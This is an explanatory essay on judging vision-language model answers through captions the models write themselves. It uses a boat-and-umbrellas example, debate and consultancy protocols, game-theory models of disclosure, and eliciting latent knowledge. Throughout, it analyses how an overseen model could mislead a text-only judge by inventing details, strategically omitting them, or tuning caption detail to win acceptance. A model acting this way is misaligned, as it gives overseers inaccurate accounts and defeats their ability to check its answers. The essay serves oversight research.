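# Text-only oversight of vision-language models through captions the models write themselves

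## How a text-only overseer comes to depend on the model's own captions

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text, such as an answer to a question about a photograph. Text-only oversight means trying to judge whether that answer is right without looking at the photograph. The overseer, a person or a language model that cannot take images, knows the photograph only through a description, and the model that gave the answer may well have written that description.

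Adhikari and Lapata (2025) give an example in *Debating for Better Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*. A photograph shows people in a boat, and the question is "Is the blue umbrella under the black umbrella?" Two vision-language models each supplied a caption. One caption describes a group of people travelling along a river or canal in a boat that is mainly white with a red outer deck. The other describes a small red and white boat in a narrow channel between brick walls and greenery, with several passengers standing. The figure cuts both captions short, and neither printed part mentions an umbrella.

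Some notation helps. Call the image $x$ and the question $q$. The overseen model $M$, whose answer is under judgement, sees both and returns an answer $a$ and a caption $c$ ("caption" covers any text description of an image, from one sentence to several paragraphs). The text-only judge $J$, which some papers call a blind judge, sees the question, the answer and the caption, and returns a verdict $v$:

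$$(a, c) = M(x, q), \qquad v = J(q, a, c) \in \{\text{accept}, \text{reject}\}.$$

The image does not appear in $J$. The judge's only information about the photograph comes from $a$ and $c$, and $M$ produces both, so control of the caption strongly affects what the judge can infer. If two different boat photographs lead the model to produce the same "yes" and the same caption, the judge has no basis for distinguishing them, even if the blue umbrella is under the black one in the first and at the other end of the boat in the second.

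Two numbers describe how well such a judge performs. The no-caption baseline is its accuracy when it gets the question and the answer but no description of the image. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), an early comparison of judging with and without a description, included judges with no visual input and judges that got a detailed description by GPT-4V instead of the image. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts as right. Accuracy alone can hide a bad judge, because a judge that accepts every answer is right exactly as often as the overseen model.

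The umbrella question is worded like those in MME, a benchmark that asks two yes-or-no questions about each image, one with the correct answer "yes" and one with the correct answer "no". A judge who sees only the question should therefore expect to be right about half the time. Learning that the model answered "yes" helps only to the extent that the judge knows how reliable the model is on such questions, and the printed lines about the boat and its passengers add almost nothing.

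### Why the overseer cannot see the image

In most vision-language models, an image encoder converts the picture into numerical vectors, and a small network called a projector maps these into the space in which the language model represents text. The language model then processes the resulting "visual tokens" together with the question and generates a reply one token at a time. A smartphone photo of 2048 by 1024 pixels took 576 visual tokens in LLaVA 1.5 and takes 2,678 in the newer Qwen2.5-VL, according to *VisionThink* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025). The paper puts the computation at $T(4nd^2 + 2n^2d + 2ndm)$ operations for a model with $T$ layers, hidden size $d$ and intermediate size $m$, where $n$ is the length of the whole sequence. The image is often by far the largest part of $n$, and a judge that reads a paragraph instead of the picture avoids the computation the visual tokens require.

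The language model generates both the caption and the answer, and nothing in this architecture forces them to agree with each other or with the image. The model can also generate either one without a usable image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that these models answer questions about images they were never shown. A caption is therefore generated text, like the answer, rather than a direct record of what the encoder registered.

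One reason to use a text-only overseer is cost. Language models are a cheap substitute for human raters, though most of their grading has been limited to text, as *Flex-Judge* (2025) points out. Much of it works well because someone who knows the image has already written down the right answer. Yang and colleagues train their model on a reward of 0 or 1 from a language model that compares the answer with the known one purely in text, to keep out biases from the visual content and the weaknesses of current vision-language models. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026), one of the judges gets only the question, the "visual truth" and the model's answer. Its scores differed by 0.8 percentage points on average from those of the study's main judge, and a person who did look at the images accepted at least 99.2 per cent of the main judge's labels for each of six models. Grading in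 text is therefore not much of an obstacle when someone trustworthy supplies the facts, but it becomes a problem when no reference answer exists and a caption has to take its place.

Other overseers would look at the image if they had access to it. Ahmed and colleagues give the examples of a radiology report, a field in an invoice and an action by an AI agent, which are checked, if at all, by a person or program that did not see the model's input.

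Researchers also deliberately use judges that cannot see images, to study scalable oversight, which seeks ways for people to accurately supervise AI systems that are better than they are at a task. The forum post *When does debate help a weak judge?* identifies the central problem as developers wanting to train models to do things that are hard to evaluate. Nobody can yet run experiments with superhuman systems and human judges, so laboratories create a smaller gap in ability between the judge and the model. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker language models in place of human judges and tested several kinds of gap, including one in multimodal reasoning. Adhikari and Lapata likewise chose a text-only judge to mimic a lack of expertise in visual tasks.

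The substitution is imperfect because a layperson reading a brain scan has the evidence but cannot interpret it, while a blind judge might be able to interpret the umbrellas but cannot see them. The forum post, which deals with code and logic, distinguishes judges that use a critique to verify claims from judges that accept it as testimony. A weak judge of code can often check the faulty line a critic points to. A blind judge told where the blue umbrella is can do little more than check whether that statement fits the others. Results from blind judges therefore probably make the overseer's position look worse than it is when the real overseer can see some of the evidence.

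Showing the judge the image, where that is possible, is a less effective remedy than one might hope. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues find in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* that vision-language judges often pay limited attention to the image and favour the more informative answer, even when they can recognise that it conflicts with the image. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) reports that the strongest model scores 75 to 80 per cent on Multimodal RewardBench 2, a benchmark of such judging, while people score above 90.

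### Consultancy and debate

A judge that receives an answer and a caption all at once can do little but read them, so researchers have borrowed two protocols that give it more to base its judgment on.

Consultancy is a protocol in which one model argues for an answer and the judge may question it. Adhikari and Lapata's version lasts two rounds, and at the end of each the judge picks an answer based on the question, the caption and the consultant's arguments.

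Debate is a protocol in which two models argue for different answers before a judge. In Adhikari and Lapata's version, both debaters see the image and each other's earlier statements. After two rounds, the judge decides based on the transcript and two captions, one from each debater.

In the notation above, with $t$ for the transcript, the consultancy judge computes $J(q, t, c)$ and the debate judge computes $J(q, t, c_1, c_2)$. Neither judge sees the image, but debate adds a second advocate with a reason to object to the first. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a study of reading comprehension in which the judge cannot read the story, attributes the weakness of a single advocate to the judge not learning how strong the other answer is, being unable to compare two arguments side by side, and being easier to exploit without an adversary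 present. Adhikari and Lapata also found that their judge did better with debate than with consultancy.

In the earlier experiments on long texts, debaters could use a citing mechanism to show the judge passages from the story. A genuine passage is part of the evidence itself, so debaters could slant it only by choosing which passages to show. They cannot show part of a photograph to a judge that reads only text, so Adhikari and Lapata's judge checks the arguments against captions that the debaters supply.

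Adhikari and Lapata also depart from earlier experiments, which assigned each debater an answer to defend whether or not the model would have chosen it. They let models argue only for answers they had themselves given, and only on questions where two models disagreed, although they still prompt each debater to find premises in favour of "the answer assigned to you". A debater who is wrong has therefore usually misread the picture. This makes the set-up a fair test of honest error, but it only weakly tests what a model might do if it knew the right answer and had a reason to hide it.

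### Who writes the caption, and when

How much a judge can rely on a caption depends on who wrote it and what the writer knew at the time. A caption is independent if it was written by a person or by another model with no stake in the answer, and self-written if by the overseen model. The writer may describe the image before seeing the question (a question-blind caption), with the question in view, or after the answer is fixed.

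A caption written without knowledge of the question is the hardest to slant, but also the most likely to miss the point. *VisIT-Bench* (2023), a benchmark of instructions about images, includes a small experiment on 150 images in which GPT-4 worked from text alone. It responded correctly in 91 per cent of cases when it had captions that annotators wrote with the instruction in view, and in 31 per cent when it had captions from BLIP-2, a general captioning model. The captions also differed in who wrote them and how detailed they were, so the whole 60-point gap cannot be attributed to whether the writer had seen the instruction. The two captions of the boat still make the direction of the effect believable, since a writer who doesn't know that the question is about umbrellas has little reason to mention them.

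A captioner that sees the question may introduce a different fault, answer leakage, in which the caption states or hints at the answer instead of describing what supports it. *VisuLogic* (2025), a benchmark of visual puzzles, guards against this by showing GPT-4o the question with each image but telling it there is no need to answer. GPT-4o still had trouble describing the details of these images accurately. Using an independent captioner removes the incentive to mislead but doesn't prevent such errors, and the captioner may be only partly independent. Ahmed and colleagues give their judge captions from Qwen3-VL-32B, which produced none of the answers under test, but some of those answers came from older Qwen models, and related models may well share blind spots.

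| Writer | Before the question | With the question in view | After the answer is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | No control for the overseen model (alt text on a web page) | No control (annotators in *VisIT-Bench*) | Indirect at most: the answer may sway a writer who has read it |
| Independent model | No control (BLIP-2 in the same experiment) | No control (GPT-4o in *VisuLogic*) | Indirect at most, for the same reason |
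| Overseen model | Some: it can invent or skip details, but cannot fit them to a question it has not seen | Strong: it can choose details with the question in mind | Strongest: it can choose details that favour its answer |

Only the bottom row gives the overseen model direct control, and that control increases from left to right. To enforce the bottom-left cell, an overseer has to ask for the caption first and withhold the question until the model has written it. This stops the model from tailoring the caption to the question, but the model may still make the same mistake in both the caption and the answer, such as taking a blue coat for an umbrella. Adhikari and Lapata's captions belong somewhere in this row, but it is hard to tell exactly where because they tell the judge only that the debaters gave a detailed description separately from their answers. The missing umbrellas could mean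 that the caption was written without seeing the question, or that it mentions umbrellas further on.

An overseer might still use the model's own captions (the bottom row) because people are slow and expensive, and an independent model is a second system that has to process the image. The overseen model already has the image. If it is also the most capable system available, which is the case scalable oversight is meant for, any independent describer will detect less in the image than it does.

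### Three more captions for the boat

Suppose the model has answered "yes" and its caption continues past where the figure cuts it off. In the best case, the caption describes the whole boat accurately: a passenger at the front holds a black umbrella, and a blue one is directly below it, half hidden. The judge can check the answer against the caption as it would check a claim against a passage, and it accepts the answer. If an equally full caption had put the blue umbrella at the stern, the judge would have caught the wrong "yes".

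Adhikari and Lapata's appendix contains a text very much like this full caption, with the black umbrella at the front of the boat and the blue one beneath it, partly obscured. A language model with no access to the photograph wrote it from the judge's verdict and the debaters' captions, under a prompt to write "as if you can see the image". The text therefore records what the judge concluded and doesn't establish where the umbrellas were, though nobody could tell this from the wording.

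The caption could also place the blue umbrella under the black one when the photograph shows it at the stern. This is a hallucinated detail, something a caption states that is not in the image, whether or not the model intends to mislead. The text can match the accurate caption word for word, so a judge that accepted "yes" with the accurate caption has the same reason to accept it again, but accepting it now adds to the false acceptance rate. The judge's instructions in Adhikari and Lapata's debates offer little protection. The judge rates each premise from 1 to 3 on relevance, acceptability, credibility and consistency with the image description. Acceptability depends on common sense and agreement with the debater's other premises, credibility rises with detail, and consistency is checked against the same debater's description. An invented umbrella with a colour and a position, repeated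 in caption and argument, can score 3 on all four. Adhikari and Lapata warn that an eloquent model with hallucinatory descriptions can lead the judge to false conclusions.

In the last case the photograph and the wrong "yes" stay the same, and the caption accurately describes the boat, the brick walls and the passengers but doesn't mention the umbrellas. The model may have left them out because it had not seen the question or had little room. It may also have left them out because the blue umbrella's real position counts against the answer, which would make the omission strategic. *Debate with Images*, a study of deception in vision-language models, similarly distinguishes an ordinary mistake from noticing an important visual fact and then hiding it. The judge can't tell from the caption which of these happened, because the text is identical in either case.

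A text-only judge can still treat an omission as suspicious. The consistency rule forbids premises that contradict the description but permits premises that add to it. In the one full judgment in Adhikari and Lapata's appendix, the judge was stricter than the rule. The question was whether a scene held fewer gray cars than small metallic minivans, and the judge marked one debater down because its description mentioned clouds and sky but no vehicles. A judge this strict would count the missing blue umbrella against the boat caption, but it would also penalize an honest model that wrote a general description before anyone asked about umbrellas. In consultancy, the judge can ask where the umbrella is, but the model that left it out gives the answer. In debate, an opponent can volunteer that the umbrella is at the stern, which gives the judge two accounts of the boat to choose between.

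## Theory: what a judge can infer from a caption the judged model controls

The boat captions are one example of a limit on every text-only judge. When a model's answer about an image is wrong, the model may still be able to give that image any caption it would write for an image where the answer is right. If so, the judge may do no better with the caption than without it.

### The indistinguishability argument

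Let $p$ be the chance that the answer is right, as the judge would estimate it from the question and the answer alone. The model writes caption $c$ with probability $\sigma_R(c)$ when its answer is right and $\sigma_W(c)$ when its answer is wrong. After reading $c$, the judge accepts with probability $\alpha(c)$. Its accuracy is then

$$p\sum_c \sigma_R(c)\,\alpha(c) + (1-p)\sum_c \sigma_W(c)\,\bigl(1-\alpha(c)\bigr).$$

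The first sum is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and the second is the share of wrong answers that it rejects.

Now suppose that the model gains from acceptance whether or not its answer is right, and that it can write any text about any image. Whatever rule $\alpha$ the judge uses, some caption has the best chance of acceptance. Call that chance $A$. The model can write that caption when its answer is right and just as easily when its answer is wrong, so the judge accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate:

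$$\text{accuracy} = pA + (1-p)(1-A) \le \max(p,\,1-p).$$

The middle expression is linear in $A$, so it is highest at one end. Accepting everything ($A=1$) gives $p$, and rejecting everything ($A=0$) gives $1-p$. Any acceptance rate in between does worse than the better of these two, unless $p$ is one half. With $p = 0.7$, a judge that accepts 70 per cent of answers at random is right only $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 58$ per cent of the time.

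The argument holds however intelligent the judge is. A cleverer judge has a different $\alpha$, which only changes which caption is best to write. The argument also doesn't require any intent to deceive. A model that mistakes a blue coat for an umbrella may write the same caption it would write for a real umbrella, and for errors of that kind $\sigma_W$ matches $\sigma_R$ without any planning.

The argument assumes that the model can write any caption, but many models won't use that freedom. An honest model might describe pictures well but sometimes answer carelessly, so that its caption contradicts half of its wrong answers and none of its right ones. A judge that rejects only the contradicted answers would then be right 85 per cent of the time at $p = 0.7$. The limit is therefore a worst case. If a judge beats its no-caption baseline in an experiment, the result shows only that this particular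 model did not write the most persuasive caption for each wrong answer. A model under more pressure to get its answers accepted might still do so.

The other assumption is that the judge knows nothing else about the image. The judge can still have general knowledge about questions, because $p$ already includes it and can differ from question to question. Suppose a model is right 95 per cent of the time on easy questions and 45 per cent on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. The model is right 70 per cent of the time overall, but a judge that can tell easy questions from hard ones will accept the answers to the easy ones, reject the answers to the hard ones and be right 75 per cent of the time without any caption. An experimenter who took 70 per cent as the baseline would wrongly credit the captions with the extra five percentage points.

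### What an independent check adds

A judge can overcome the limit with information from a channel the model doesn't control, such as an independent caption, a person who opens the photograph, or a separate program that locates umbrellas.

A judge might see 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong, where every wrong answer comes with a false caption that supports it. If the judge accepts everything, its accuracy is 70 per cent. If it uses a check that catches half of the false captions and never rejects a true one, it rejects 15 wrong answers and accepts the other 85, of which 70 are right. Its accuracy rises to 85 per cent, its false acceptance rate falls from 100 to 50 per cent, and an accepted answer is right with probability $0.7/0.85$, or about 82 per cent.

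Real checks also reject some true captions. If the check catches a share $d$ of the false ones and wrongly rejects a share $f$ of the true ones, a judge that follows it has accuracy $p(1-f) + (1-p)d$. This beats accepting everything only if

$$f < d\,\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

At $p = 0.7$ and $d = 0.5$, the check can reject up to 21 per cent of true captions before it does more harm than good. At $p = 0.9$ and the same $d$, the limit is below 6 per cent because there are more right answers to lose, so a weak check can make oversight of a good model worse.

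The check can also be too weak to help when $p$ is low. At $p = 0.3$, a judge without a check does best by rejecting everything, which is right 70 per cent of the time. If the check catches half of the false captions, an answer that passes it is still right only $0.3/0.65$, or 46 per cent, of the time, so the judge should still reject everything.

The detection rate $d$ also has to hold for captions written by a model that can anticipate the check. If the program only counts umbrellas, a caption that gives the correct number but misplaces them always passes. A check for false statements also passes an accurate caption that leaves out the umbrellas.

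### Captions that may be false

Economists have studied this situation since the early 1980s, with a salesman or a prosecutor in the role of the vision-language model. Their models differ mainly in what the informed party can say.

The least restrictive is cheap talk, in which a message need not be true and sending it does not itself affect either party's payoff. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a sender who knows a fact and a receiver whose action affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, the sender divides the range of possible facts into segments and in effect reports only which segment contains the true one. The receiver does better as the two parties' preferences become more alike. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found incorrect statements in the proof and repaired it, so the theorem still holds.

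An example with numbers helps here. Let $\theta$ be the fraction of the blue umbrella that the black one covers, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The judge wants to estimate $\theta$, and the model gains most when the estimate comes out $b$ too high. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of a course at MIT, derives the condition that the boundaries between segments must meet:

$$\theta_{n+1} = 2\theta_n - \theta_{n-1} + 4b.$$

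With $b = 0.1$, at most two segments fit, and the boundary between them is at 0.3. The judge can learn only whether the overlap is above or below 0.3, and it estimates 0.65 or 0.15 accordingly. When the overlap is exactly 0.3, the best estimate for the model is 0.4, which is equally far from both, so the two messages are equally good for it. Below 0.3 the lower estimate is better for the model, and above 0.3 the higher one is, so the judge can believe this coarse report. Once $b$ reaches 0.25, the judge can learn nothing about the overlap from the caption.

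The judge and the model have fewer interests in common when the judge accepts or rejects an answer than when it estimates an overlap. A model that gains from acceptance prefers it on every image, and Wolitzky lists games with this preference among those in which every equilibrium is uninformative. Strictly speaking, the captions could still carry some information about the boat, but not enough to improve the judge's accuracy.

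Changing the question can restore some common interest. Wolitzky describes an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The seller gains equally from either sale, so he loses nothing by truthfully naming the better good. The chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and both sides benefit. An overseer could likewise tell a model that at most one of two answers will be accepted, then ask which one the image supports better. But Wolitzky is unsure how robust such equilibria are. If the model even slightly preferred one answer for some other reason, that preference might decide the ranking instead of the evidence.

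A second sender can help too. If the receiver can threaten to take an action that both senders dislike whenever their reports differ, an equilibrium exists in which both tell the truth. Debate, as usually set up, gives the judge no such threat because one debater's loss is the other's win. A judge allowed to throw out both answers would have such a threat, but carrying it out would punish the honest debater as well. The threat also wouldn't expose a mistake about the boat that both models make, because their reports would agree.

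### Captions that may omit but not lie

Suppose instead that the model can leave things out but cannot state anything false. The result is then very different, as Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains with a box of apples. Buyers know that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. If the seller says nothing, a buyer can conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", the buyer can conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Buyers assume the lowest number consistent with the statement, so the seller's best response is to disclose the true number.

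Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves this for a salesman with $N$ pieces of data, any of which he may conceal but not misreport. The salesman could always disclose everything, so whatever he reports must leave the buyer's estimate of quality at least as high as full disclosure would. But a rational buyer's estimates are right on average, so if they were too high in some cases, they would have to be too low in others. They must therefore equal the full-disclosure estimates in every case. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

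In the boat example, a sceptical judge would treat a caption that omits the umbrellas as evidence that the blue one is in the wrong place. A model with a right answer would then mention the blue umbrella, so only wrong answers would have captions that omit it. The judge would be right every time, even though the model's only objective is to have its answers accepted.

Milgrom's buyer, however, purchases more with every rise in expected quality, whereas a judge that only accepts or rejects does not reward every rise. At $p = 0.7$, a judge that accepts silent captions is right 70 per cent of the time, and a model whose answers are already all accepted gains nothing by saying more. To get full disclosure, the judge has to adopt a policy of rejecting silent captions or give graded scores that rise with the evidence.

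Limited space weakens the result further. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only $k$ of the $N$ facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the $k$ most favourable. The buyer can then infer only that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. The same limit always applies to captions, because a paragraph can't report every fact in a photograph. When a single fact settles the question, as with the umbrellas, one sentence is enough, but the model has to know which fact that is. If the question is withheld from the model, the judge can therefore no longer draw conclusions from a caption that doesn't mention the umbrellas.

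Not knowing what the model saw is the most damaging problem for a judge that cannot see the image. Milgrom points out that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, gives two theories of why managers withhold news that their firms could safely release, and one drops this condition. If investors can't tell whether a manager has any news, a manager with bad news can pass for one with none. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose product tests sometimes come back inconclusive. He announces good results and says nothing about bad ones, and buyers can't tell whether he is hiding a bad result or learned nothing.

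The umbrella may be too small to make out, or half hidden behind a passenger. Let $s$ be the chance that the model can make out where it is, and suppose for simplicity that the answer is right with probability $p$ either way. The model mentions the umbrella when it supports the answer and leaves it out otherwise. After a silent caption, the chance that the answer is right is

$$\frac{(1-s)\,p}{(1-s)\,p + (1-p)}.$$

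With $p = 0.7$ and $s = 1$, this probability is zero, and the judge should reject. With $s = 0.8$ it is 32 per cent. The judge should still reject, and its overall accuracy is 86 per cent. All of its errors are rejections of right answers whose evidence the model could not see. With $s = 0.5$ the probability is 54 per cent, so the judge should accept answers with silent captions along with the rest, and its accuracy falls back to 70 per cent. When $s$ is below $4/7$, or about 57 per cent, the captions don't help a judge that must accept or reject, even though the model never lies.

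An overseer therefore gains by finding out what the model can see, for instance by testing it on similar photographs with known contents. *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* (Dye) finds that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has received information. Independent evidence can also lead a sender to disclose what it has withheld. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Kwon, 1988) considers investors who learn bad news for themselves. Managers then disclose what they had withheld if it shows that matters are less bad than investors feared. A judge with even a rough independent description of the image might get a similar response by telling the model what the image appears to show.

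Lying is easy to rule out in an economic model but hard to prevent in a caption. A vision-language model that can reveal only real pixels of the image cannot fabricate them, whereas one that writes a caption can mention an umbrella that isn't in the image.

### Captions whose level of detail the model fixes in advance

A model might also do well with captions that are always true by choosing how much detail to give. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, study a sender who chooses which investigation to run and must then report the result honestly. Their example is a prosecutor facing a judge who believes 30 per cent of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The judge convicts nobody if there is no investigation and 30 per cent of defendants if the investigation is perfect.

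The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that gives one of two results, $g$ or $i$. Every guilty defendant gets $g$, and so do 3/7 of the innocent ones. The chance of $g$ is $0.3 + 0.7 \times 3/7 = 0.6$, and the chance of guilt given $g$ is $0.3/0.6 = 0.5$, just enough to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60 per cent of defendants, and half of those she convicts are innocent, even though she knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

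In the umbrella case, suppose a model is right on 30 per cent of questions like this one. Its caption mentions that the umbrellas overlap whenever they do, but never gives their positions more precisely. The umbrellas overlap in every photograph where the blue one is under the black one, and in 3/7 of the others. If the judge accepts whenever the caption mentions an overlap, it accepts 60 per cent of the time and is right 70 per cent of the time. It would be just as accurate if it rejected everything, so the caption raises the model's acceptance rate from 0 to 60 per cent without improving the judge's accuracy.

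Kamenica and Gentzkow stress that their sender cannot distort or conceal the result after it is known. A vision-language model could come close to meeting this condition if it always described things at a certain level of detail, whatever the image, and the judge knew this habit. Training fixes many such habits before the model sees a particular image, and training on a judge's approval might select the habits that work in the model's favor.

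A stricter judge does much better against this kind of persuasion. If the judge accepts only at 90 per cent confidence, the model has to make its reports more precise to get anything accepted. The model's best policy then gets one third of its answers accepted, 90 per cent of them right, and the judge's overall accuracy rises to 97 per cent. Strictness doesn't help against cheap talk, because the judge would reject every answer, even from a model that is right 70 per cent of the time.

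If a judge accepts an answer whenever it is at least as likely to be right as wrong, the acceptance rate and accuracy are as follows.

| What limits the caption | Model right 70% of the time | Model right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Accepts 100%, accuracy 70% | Accepts 0%, accuracy 70% |
| Nothing, but an independent check catches half of the false captions | Accepts 85%, accuracy 85% | Accepts 0%, accuracy 70% |
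| No false statements; the model always sees the decisive detail and the judge rejects silence | Accepts 70%, accuracy 100% | Accepts 30%, accuracy 100% |
| No false statements; the model sees the decisive detail half the time | Accepts 100%, accuracy 70% | Accepts 15%, accuracy 85% |
| No false statements; the model fixes the level of detail in advance to suit itself | Accepts 100%, accuracy 70% | Accepts 60%, accuracy 70% |

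### Eliciting latent knowledge

The economic models take the sender's aims as given, but a developer can shape a model's aims through training and could try to train it to report what it sees. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain why this is hard. They imagine a system trained to predict what cameras and other sensors will show. People use its predictions to choose actions whose results look good. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine whatever is happening. The predictor may represent the tampering internally even though it never appears on screen. The problem is to train a "reporter", a part of the system that answers questions, to give people that information.

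The training could produce two different reporters. One translates the predictor's internal picture of the world into human terms. The other, which *Prizes for ELK proposals* calls a "human simulator", takes only the observations from the predictor and fills in the rest as a human would. If people write the training answers for situations they understand, both reporters score perfectly, because what a human would believe in those situations is true. Their answers differ only when the human would be wrong. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an account for general readers, concludes that the training gives a system no reason to prefer telling the truth over telling people what they think is the truth.

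A captioner could go wrong in the same way by writing whatever a reader who hasn't seen the photograph would believe, given the question and answer, instead of describing the photograph. If text-only judges supply the training signal, a believable invention gets as much reward as an accurate description. The simulator may also be easier to learn here than in the original problem, because the reader has no camera feed to check the caption against.

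Captions are easier in another respect, because someone can usually look at the photograph of the boat, whereas Christiano and colleagues are concerned with facts that may be beyond any human to check. If people who see the images mark the captions in training, the describer and the simulator no longer get the same marks, and training can favour the describer. This does not work for images that people cannot interpret either, such as a scan with a pattern that no radiologist has learned to recognize, so the original problem remains in full for those images.

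### Can questioning, plausibility or audits rescue the judge?

The indistinguishability argument treats the caption as one finished text, but in consultancy the judge can also question the model. Questioning helps only if the model cannot keep up a false account. The judge can ask what the passenger beside the umbrella is wearing, or which way the shadows fall, and a false account may eventually contradict itself. Formally, though, questioning only replaces the caption $c$ with a longer text, and the limit still holds if the model can produce, for a wrong answer, every conversation it could produce for a right one.

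It probably isn't for the umbrellas, because the model can imagine the same boat with one umbrella moved and answer every question from that imagined scene. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a similar reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick one possible world that fits the observations, then answers as though that world were real. This also casts doubt on the common refinement of questioning several copies of the model separately and comparing their answers. Copies that use the same image as the seed could in principle arrive at the same false scene without communicating.

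Questioning the model seems more useful against careless errors than deliberate ones, since a model that invented an umbrella in passing may well describe it differently the second time. Questioning should also work better when many other details depend on the false one, as when a changed number has to agree with totals elsewhere in a chart. But if the model's answers stay consistent through a long conversation, the judge has learned mainly that the model is competent.

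The second objection is that some captions are implausible. A judge would be right to doubt a caption that puts a giraffe in the boat, but a model that chooses its own text can write a plausible one. A judge that marks down strange captions will also penalize a model that accurately reports a strange scene, such as one umbrella held directly under another. The value of $p$ already reflects the judge's sense of how often such things happen.

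Comparing captions in bulk looks more promising. If a judge knows that umbrellas are arranged this way in 30 per cent of the photographs, but the captions describe them that way in 60 per cent, she can tell that some captions are false, but not which ones. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge likewise knows that half the people she convicts are innocent, but not which half. Bulk comparison can give an overseer reason to stop trusting a model, but it doesn't help with individual answers.

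Later audits are the strongest of these replies, because they check the caption against the image. Grossman's sellers tell the truth because a buyer can weigh the diamond afterwards and return it. Suppose that acceptance is worth 1 to the model, that an inspector later checks a random share $r$ of the images, and that the model receives a penalty of $L$ for each false caption the inspector finds. Lying has a negative expected payoff when $rL > 1$. If the inspector checks 5 per cent of images, the penalty must be more than 20 times the value of acceptance.

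Weaker penalties leave the judge somewhere between cheap talk and truthful disclosure. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats these as the two ends of a continuum, and Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, shows that his model approaches pure cheap talk as the costs of misreporting shrink. It's also not obvious what $L$ would be for a vision-language model, which pays no fines. A penalty has to work either through training that changes how the model writes captions or through the model's expectation that its developers will retrain or withdraw it. Such an expectation won't deter a model that doesn't act on it.

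Audits also need statements that someone can check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague to verify. An overseer who plans to audit should ask for captions that give specific details, such as "the blue umbrella is directly below the black one, at the front of the boat". A caption that describes the umbrellas only as "close together" could pass any audit.

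Even if an audit deterred every false statement, the model could still leave things out. An inspector who opens the photograph can see that the caption omits the blue umbrella at the stern. To punish the omission fairly, the inspector would also have to know that the model had detected the umbrella, which the photograph alone can't show.

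## Games in which evidence can be withheld but not invented

To study omission alone, an experimenter can replace the caption with pieces of the image. A player with a stake in the judge's decision picks which pieces the judge sees. The pieces are real, so the player can mislead only by leaving some out. These games resemble the disclosure models, in which a seller may withhold information but not lie. However, the judge is a small neural network instead of a perfectly rational buyer.

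### The pixel game of 2018

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, built such a game from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. Two debaters see an image that the judge does not. One has to defend the true digit and the other a false one. They announce their digits, then take turns revealing one nonzero pixel, which is always part of the pen stroke, until the judge has four or six. The judge picks whichever of the two announced digits it scores higher.

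The judge is an image classifier that Irving and colleagues trained on randomly chosen nonzero pixels before the debates and then left unchanged. It identifies the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time from six random pixels and 48.2 per cent from four. The debaters need no training, because a search program chooses each move by playing out 10,000 continuations against the judge. When the debaters choose the pixels, the honest one wins 88.9 per cent of the time with six pixels and 85.2 per cent with four.

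The choice of pixels probably doesn't account for the whole gain. With random pixels the judge picks among ten digits, whereas in the debate it picks between two, and the liar must name the false one before any pixel is revealed. Irving and colleagues also ran a version in which the liar commits to nothing and wins whenever the judge's top choice among all ten digits is wrong. The judge then has the same task as with random pixels, and its accuracy is 74.4 per cent with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four, which is 15 and 11.5 points higher than with random pixels. The rest of the gain comes from making the liar commit to one digit in advance.

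The successful lies mostly involve 8s and 9s. A 5 is particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9, probably because the rules let debaters show ink but not blank background. If blank background were allowed, an honest debater could refute the 8 by pointing to an empty spot where an 8 would have a stroke. A caption can report an absence in a few words ("there is no umbrella at the stern"), but a judge that sees only text can't check whether that is true.

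The 2018 experiment has no condition with a single persuader, so it can't separate the benefit of two opposed players from the benefit of having anyone informed pick the pixels. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that condition, called consultancy, was first used as a baseline in later human experiments, in which members of New York University's debate team argued before judges who could not read the story at issue. Debate did significantly better than consultancy on that one kind of task.

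### A single player against a frozen judge

*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong with code and data under the handles emparu and eruzak, makes the missing comparison for images. It divides each image into 36 cells and lets the judge see four. The images come from MNIST, FashionMNIST (items of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), each with ten classes. Each dataset appears in its original form and in a "whitened" form, for six variants in total. Whitening gives every class the same average image and removes the correlations between pixels within a class, so a linear classifier can do no better than chance.

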